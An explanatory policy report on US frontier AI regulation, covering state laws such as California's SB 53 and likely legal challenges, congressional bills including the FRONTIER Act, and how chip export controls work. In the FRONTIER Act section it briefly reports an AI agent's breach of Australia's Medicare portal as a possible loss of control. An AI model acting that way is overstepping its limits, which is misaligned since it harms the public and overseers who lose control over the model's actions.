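The complaint about a patchwork of state laws has a precedent. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, because Arkansas required straight ones and a driver going from one state to the other would have had to change them. Developers would have a similar problem if California required a model to refuse certain questions and Texas required it to answer them. At present the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can comply with all three.

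A state law that prohibited the release of dangerous models would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. A developer could hardly release a model in 49 states and keep it out of California, so one state's ban could in effect apply nationwide. The states have therefore made their laws easier to defend by removing the provisions that would have done the most to prevent a catastrophe.

### Compelled speech

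A First Amendment challenge is the most serious threat to SB 53. The amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and SB 53 makes companies publish their views on a contested subject.

Manatt expects the Justice Department to argue that a model's outputs are expressive speech and that safeguards required by states restrict that speech based on its content. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide. But SB 53 regulates what the developer tells the public, so a challenger would do better to focus on the developer's speech than on the chatbot's output.

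States have more freedom to make businesses disclose facts than to make them express opinions. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. Under that case, a state may generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts usually review other compelled statements much more strictly.

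The worst precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the federal appeals court that covers the state. A California law made large social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they handled that content. The court found that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial questions. A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53, which requires it to explain publicly how it assesses catastrophic risk, because experts disagree about whether a model poses such a risk.

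California can reasonably answer that a developer reporting how its model performed on a biological weapons test is describing its own product, while a social media company defining hate speech is describing which opinions it will tolerate from its users. SB 53 also lets a developer write in its framework that it considers the danger exaggerated, as long as the statement is honest and the framework covers the required subjects. Most of the largest developers published such frameworks before they had to, which makes it harder to argue that they are an intolerable burden.

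A court could strike down the public assessments of catastrophic risk and leave the rest of the act in force. The assessments are the most vulnerable duty because they require judgement. Incident reports to state officials look much safer, since governments have long required businesses to report accidents, and the whistleblower protections do not require the company to say anything.

The case would also need a plaintiff, and courts have been reluctant to let the federal government sue over other people's constitutional rights unless a statute allows it. The Justice Department would therefore probably need a company to sue first, as xAI did in Colorado. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues) suggests that the department's support there could encourage more private challenges. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it,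 and six companies have since promised the White House that they will monitor their models and hire auditors. Any of these companies would have some trouble arguing that it could not also disclose its practices to California.

### Broadband money

The funding condition concerns a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet to places without it. The administration told states to build the networks more cheaply, which left roughly half of the money unspent. Trump's order would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for the leftover "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies may also ask a state to promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant.

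Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the conditions must be clear when a state accepts the money, and they must relate to the purpose of the programme. Drinking ages are obviously connected to road safety, but SB 53 has no such connection to laying cable in rural California. Apparently for this reason, Trump's order requires Commerce's notice to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks.

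A more basic objection is that Congress did not set this condition. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, because Congress had not authorized him to. The administration can reply that the 2021 statute gives Commerce some discretion over how states use leftover money. But approving a state's spending plans is quite different from punishing the state for an unrelated law, and the states would probably win that argument.

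States would have less success arguing that the condition coerces them. In 2012 the Supreme Court found that Congress had gone too far when it threatened states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding, which made up more than a tenth of an average state's budget. California's entire share of the broadband programme was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of the state's annual spending, so it can afford to keep SB 53 and lose the leftover money. A poorer state that has not yet passed a frontier AI law may well decide to delay passing one.

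## Bills in Congress for a national standard

The administration's lawsuits are weak partly because no federal statute displaces state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered two measures that would have done so and dropped both. Most of the 2026 proposals try to make preemption more acceptable by adding federal safety duties for frontier developers. Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of them by early December.

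### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But everything in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money.

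The moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Many state AI laws deal with fake nude images, children's safety or fraud, and few politicians want to be seen blocking those. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, also wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exemptions, but then decided the exemptions were too weak and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to delete the provision.

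The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to delete it once they knew they had lost. Still, they had failed to find 50 votes in a Senate with 53 Republicans.

Later that year Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, as Trump wanted, but gave up too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump signed his December order against state AI laws soon afterwards.

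### From preemption alone to safety duties

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a much stricter bill in September 2025. It would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria. The Energy Department would run the tests, including attempts to find a model's vulnerabilities, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the programme as a way to give Congress evidence for later rules, but in the meantime the programme would work as a licensing system.

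The White House took the opposite approach in March 2026, when it published the recommendations to Congress that Trump's December order had called for. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models but to let them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child safety. It did not want a new federal AI regulator, and it did not ask Congress to require frontier developers to test their models or report on them. The proposal resembled the moratorium but had more exceptions.

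In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered Democrats more in return. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest laboratories would have faced audits twice a year.

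The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little connection to catastrophic risk. This breadth was the draft's main weakness. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law.

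### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It was part of the larger June framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House numbered it H.R. 9925 and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

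The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as a developer grows:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the past three years.
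- A very large developer must also hire an evaluator that Commerce has licensed. This applies above $5 billion in revenue and from $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, which closes part of a gap in the state laws. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the Act but not under California's law. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the Act's heavier duties.

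The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a much better definition of an incident than California's. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal might count as a loss of control, though the bill does not define that phrase.

The bill could weaken over time because Commerce can raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2029 might be more dangerous than one trained with 10^26 in 2026. Commerce would have to ask Congress to lower the computing threshold in response.

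The licensed evaluators would also start work late. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. Even if it licensed the first evaluator that day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. Those developers have been releasing new models at least every few months.

### The autumn drafts

In September, Senate negotiators led by Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its terms, which Reuters learned from two aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe,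 and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required documents, because a developer could complete every part of a safety framework and still breach the duty by ignoring an obvious danger. But a court usually decides what reasonable care would have been only after the harm has happened, which is of little use if the harm is a released pathogen. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

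On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Under the draft, the company's evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

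On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Both proposals would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government an emergency power to stop a model, but only the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still taking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

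The table gives the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Evaluation and reporting | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | AI developers in general | No new duties to test or report, and no new regulator | None added | States lose the power to regulate AI development but keep many general laws |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety frameworks; outside audits twice a year | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations | Laws on AI development suspended for three years; laws on use survive |
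| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers using more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits; licensed evaluators for the largest | The commerce secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Frontier-safety laws displaced; most other laws survive |
| Senate draft (September) | Developers of the most advanced models | A duty of care; who runs the tests is undecided | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; the company can go to court | Overridden |
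| Anthropic draft (October) | Frontier developers | Outside evaluators without a licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Some laws overridden; wording to be revised |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks | The government, when a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Survives; states may go further |

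### Floor or ceiling

Suppose Congress requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and one state requires a report within 24. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model.

If the federal law is a floor, both deadlines apply, and the developer has to tell the state by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the federal government by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It would probably send the same report to both on Tuesday, so the strictest state's deadline would in effect apply nationwide. If the federal law is a ceiling, the state's deadline is void and the developer can wait until Thursday. State officials may then learn of the theft two days later, or not at all if the federal law doesn't require that they also receive the report.

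If Congress did not choose between the two laws, a court would have to. The developer can obey both by reporting on Tuesday, so the laws do not contradict each other, unlike the two avocado rules. But the developer could argue that Congress allowed 72 hours so that engineers could investigate before reporting, and that a 24-hour rule defeats this purpose. Honda won the airbag case with a similar argument.

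A state's ability to change its rules later matters more than the two days. Under a floor, a state that learned of a new kind of accident could add it to its list of reportable incidents in its next session, while under a ceiling it would have to wait for Congress or a federal agency. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this objection to the June draft, telling Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake".

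Supporters of a ceiling can fairly reply that state legislatures are not well placed to judge the most dangerous models. The federal government has the classified intelligence and the NSA's testers, and a developer can't make a separate model for each state. A single deadline also lets engineers deal with one set of officials during an emergency. These arguments support a good federal law, but the case for a ceiling is poor if the federal standard requires less than three states already do.

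The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The summary names the three state frontier laws as targets. States would keep their laws on children, on their own purchases of AI and on how businesses use it. However, the summary gives no end date for the preemption, so it might last much longer than the June draft's, which would have expired after three years.

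In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, far more than the state laws allow. This partly addresses the concern that a ceiling leaves enforcement to an administration that thinks companies should police themselves. But the bill bars a state from suing over a violation while the Justice Department is already suing over it, and pauses any state suit filed earlier. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for a small amount.

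### Disclosure or the power to intervene

The state laws let a developer disclose an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

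The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's draft would instead require a judge's approval before the order took effect. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, a government that needs three days to persuade a judge may be too late to stop it. But a government that doesn't need a judge's approval can wrongly impose an order before any court reviews it. Anthropic experienced this in June, when Commerce forced two of its models offline without publishing its legal basis.

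The FRONTIER Act responds to that episode by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A secretary would have to give reasons, meet a burden of proof and lift the order once the danger had passed. Officials could still use export controls by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals, but it would be harder to use a trade statute for what is really a safety decision.

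The bill also uses "imminent" in a weaker sense than usual. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that the risk only has to exist today, even if the disaster might be years away. Companies would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Congress should settle the point before it passes the bill, because the emergency power depends on it.

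The licensed evaluators must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Its developer could plausibly claim that the model will save more lives than that by speeding up medical research, and so pass the test with a risk that most people would find appalling. A safer test would limit the probability of a catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

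Either quantity would still be hard to measure. METR could not confidently rule out hidden dangers in Anthropic's models, and an evaluator under this bill would have to put a rough figure on those dangers. The bill does give evaluators some reason to be careful. They must report to the developer and to Commerce at the same time, at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. They can lose their licence if a model they have verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer ignored their warning about the problem.

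None of these 2026 drafts is as strict as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers can release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop them. This places less burden on developers of harmless models, but it relies on someone noticing the danger in time.

### Developers, safety groups and unions

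Large developers have commercial reasons to want one national law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed versions. OpenAI's blueprint includes tests for severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these measures depend on testing methods that "do not yet exist", so lawmakers would first need someone to develop them. Anyone carrying out the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem.

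Most of the opposition to the June draft concerned preemption. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that "Big Tech" was celebrating, according to Gizmodo. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed it because of preemption.

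The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, now supports the bill because it leaves states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser, the US policy director of AVERI, called it the "strongest" AI safety proposal to date in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. AVERI is an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, so its praise for the auditing rules is expected, but Purser had criticized the June draft.

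Americans for Responsible Innovation also considered the bill an improvement, but objected that it still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since the sponsors' summary does not list them among the subjects to be preempted. They would be less useful, though, if employees had to report violations of a federal law to officials who had no procedure for receiving reports.

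Labour unions and consumer groups opposed the June draft, according to Tech Times. That draft included programmes to help workers affected by AI, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Unions that wanted these programmes therefore have less reason to support the Act, even though it would take less power from the states.

### The parties, the states and the public

Neither party is united. Among Republicans, Trump and Cruz want preemption, while Hawley has sought federal approval of advanced models and Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a prominent critic of AI, proposed an AI bill of rights for his state. The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium in 2025 did so because it would have stopped them from enforcing their own laws.

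Democrats mostly agree on safety duties but not on what to concede to get them. Trahan accepts some preemption to get a federal law that Republicans can support. House Democrats rejected her June draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. Jacobs calls her own bill "a floor – not a ceiling".

Voters favour regulation in general. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that most people favoured slowing AI down. Congress can infer little about preemption from this support, however, because someone who wants strict rules could reasonably prefer either a strong national law or letting states set their own rules.

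### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so they have no clear mandate on frontier models. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight of companies are now possible.

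The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then expires. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it under a new number. Members who published outlines in late November, when there was almost no time left to pass anything, were preparing for the next Congress.

The most immediate change will be in the committees, whose chairs decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the senior Democrat there, will most likely succeed him. Her amendment with Blackburn killed the moratorium. In the House, the senior Democrats are Frank Pallone on Energy and Commerce and Zoe Lofgren on Science. The party has yet to confirm any of these posts. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, so her revised bill may get more attention there than it did under the Republicans.

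Even with control of the committees, Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A bill like the SAFE AI Act, which leaves state laws alone, goes against the purpose of Trump's December order and would be an obvious candidate for a veto. A bill with broad preemption would have trouble getting past Cantwell.

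The FRONTIER Act's narrow preemption is probably the most promising basis for a compromise. Trump's views on the rest of the bill are less clear. His June order left room for mandatory licensing later, and his task force has until mid-February to propose how the government should handle AI.

Trump needs a deal more than the Democrats who want a federal floor, because the state laws stand if Congress passes nothing. Those Democrats can wait, although waiting leaves the country without an emergency power that no state law provides. Trump cannot reliably preempt the state laws without Congress, and that Congress will be Democratic.

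## How chip export controls work

The Commerce Department already enforces rules on the chips that developers need to train frontier models, while Congress is debating bills on the models themselves. The rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also puts Commerce in charge of investigating violations, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The act exempts these rules from the usual public comments on a draft, so BIS, the department's export-control bureau, often asks for comments only after a rule takes effect.

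Exporters have to work out for themselves whether a sale needs a licence, and they are liable if they get it wrong.

### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a distributor in Taiwan wants to sell a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

The distributor first classifies the goods by their code on the control list. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The H100 is in the top category, 3A090.a.

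The next step is to check the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and an H100 generally needs a licence for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missiles, many of them in Central Asia and the Middle East. In November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, but exempted buyers with an American parent company. The server therefore needs a licence for Malaysia, but its destination would not trigger the requirement if it were going to France.

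The distributor must then check the end user. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS has since November 2023 required a licence for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. The Chinese parent would trigger the requirement even if the data centre were in Paris. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that face extra restrictions. In 2025 it extended these restrictions to certain affiliates of listed organizations, but soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

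An end-use control can require a licence even when the destination and the buyer would not. BIS applies such controls to chips going into Chinese supercomputers and, since November 2026, to chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These controls often depend on what the exporter knows. The export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a distributor can't avoid the controls by not asking an obvious question.

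Some sales qualify for an exception. For example, an exporter can ship certain slower data-centre chips to China if it notifies BIS in advance and BIS does not demand a licence application. The H100 is too fast for this exception, so the distributor must apply for a licence. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most buyers outside the embargoed countries, but it excluded companies with Chinese parents, so it will probably refuse the distributor's application. Buyers in China itself faced a presumption of denial until January 2026, when BIS began reviewing applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

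### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS measures an AI chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits.

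The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly the same for both. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts the speed without sparsity.

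Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

BIS needs the second measure because buyers can connect many small chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main limit of 4,800, but the four together would do the work of an H100. Each would still have a density of 19.4, so the density test would still cover it. A designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon, because only dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors count towards the area.

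The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has a die of the same size but performs only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, and its density is about 2.91. The table checks both chips against the thresholds for data-centre chips in the February 2025 text of 3A090.

| Entry | Threshold | H100 (TPP 15,824; density 19.4) | H20 (TPP 2,368; density 2.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
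| 3A090.a.1 | TPP of 4,800 or more | Covered | Too slow |
| 3A090.a.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more | Covered | Density too low |
| 3A090.b.1 | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Above this range | TPP is 32 too low |
| 3A090.b.2 | TPP of 1,600 or more, and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Above this range | Density is 0.29 too low |

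None of these entries covers the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second, but at 150 trillion its TPP would have been exactly 2,400 and entry b.1 would have covered it. Its large die also keeps its performance density below the limit of 3.2. The same performance on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have reached that limit.

These formulas leave out memory. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can write an answer, so the H20 is much better at running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway. The January 2026 policy on sales to China limits memory speed as well as TPP, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

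Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

### Why American rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it in Taiwan. A finished chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States, but BIS still claims jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule.

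Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip can come under American jurisdiction in two ways. It may be a direct product, meaning the immediate result of using certain technology or software that is itself subject to the export rules, such as a chip design program. Or it may come from a factory where at least one essential piece of equipment, a category that includes testing machines, is a direct product of American technology.

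Almost every advanced chip meets one of these tests. Designers depend on software from American companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, and the leading factories all use American machines. One essential American machine is enough to meet the test, so TSMC could not avoid the rule by replacing most of its American equipment.

Some sales under US jurisdiction don't need a licence. The exporter must check the destination, user and use to find out whether one is required. A Taiwanese company, for example, can send H100s to an ordinary Japanese buyer without applying for a US licence. The rule on AI chips once applied only to certain countries and to companies with parent companies in embargoed countries. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

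American officials cannot easily punish a company in Taiwan, but they can cut it off from American machines, software and customers, which gives TSMC a strong reason to comply. The threat is much weaker against companies that have already lost this access. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked violating American export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. BIS saw a "high probability" that designing, making or selling such a chip had required its permission at some stage. The warning probably doesn't much worry the operator of a Beijing data centre that runs on Huawei chips.

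### Equipment and high-bandwidth memory

Restricting finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. BIS therefore controls the machines that print, etch and inspect advanced chips, as well as some of the machines' parts. A few American, Dutch and Japanese companies dominate the market for these machines. Controls on machines take effect more slowly than controls on chips because a factory can keep using the equipment it already has, but machine controls can limit the factory's output for longer.

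Machines also need people to install and maintain them. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of the most advanced chips in China, even if they do not know what the chips are for.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. An AI processor without it spends much of its time waiting for data, so China could make a good processor and still need this memory to build a good AI chip. In December 2024 BIS began requiring licences for memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. An HBM3 stack transfers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which is more than three times the limit.

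The memory control does not apply to memory that is already in the same package as a chip whose main function is processing. Nvidia could therefore equip the H20 with memory that a Chinese chipmaker was not allowed to buy separately.

### What each revision repaired

Before October 2022, BIS relied largely on knowing who would use a chip and for what. In 2015, for instance, it put four Chinese organizations on the Entity List because it believed their supercomputers supported work on nuclear weapons. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that China then set out to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, which made it harder to tell civilian customers from military ones.

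The October 2022 rule restricted chip exports to China based on the chip's specifications, regardless of the buyer. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip at the time, scored 4,992 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection. It designed the A800 and H800 for China with connections of 400 gigabytes a second and left their speed on AI calculations essentially unchanged. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this workaround by replacing the connection test with one for performance density. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies,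 which could otherwise have bought the chips abroad.

Precise thresholds make it easier for companies to design chips that stay within the rules. BIS had refused to delay the 2022 rule by six months because it expected Chinese buyers to use the time to stockpile equipment, but Nvidia could still legally sell them the A800 and H800 for about a year. Vaguer rules would have been harder to design around, but exporters already found the existing ones difficult. One company complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the calculation.

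By December 2024 the Chinese government was paying for new factories and domestic toolmakers. In response, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on more types of equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, and extended the foreign direct product rule to some machines made abroad with American technology. A companion rule added Chinese firms to the Entity List. The Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, received exemptions from much of this.

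Another gap involved orders placed by front companies. In 2024 researchers found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. A factory can rebut this presumption with figures from a designer BIS trusts or, in some cases, by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit distinguishes fairly well between phone processors, which may have about 20 billion, and chips like the H100, which has 80 billion.

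### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its most ambitious chip rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country. The administration intended it to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through countries that faced looser restrictions under earlier rules.

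The rule had three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could trade in chips almost freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo stayed largely shut out. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, were in the middle tier, where most would have had a total quota of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100 chips, at 15,824 TPP each. Trusted operators could get permission to build beyond the quota if they met security conditions, and small orders did not count towards it.

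BIS also added model weights to the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a frontier model could still run a copy of one that someone else had trained. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had already published them. BIS warned cloud companies that training a covered model for certain foreign customers was a red flag, because the customer might take the weights abroad.

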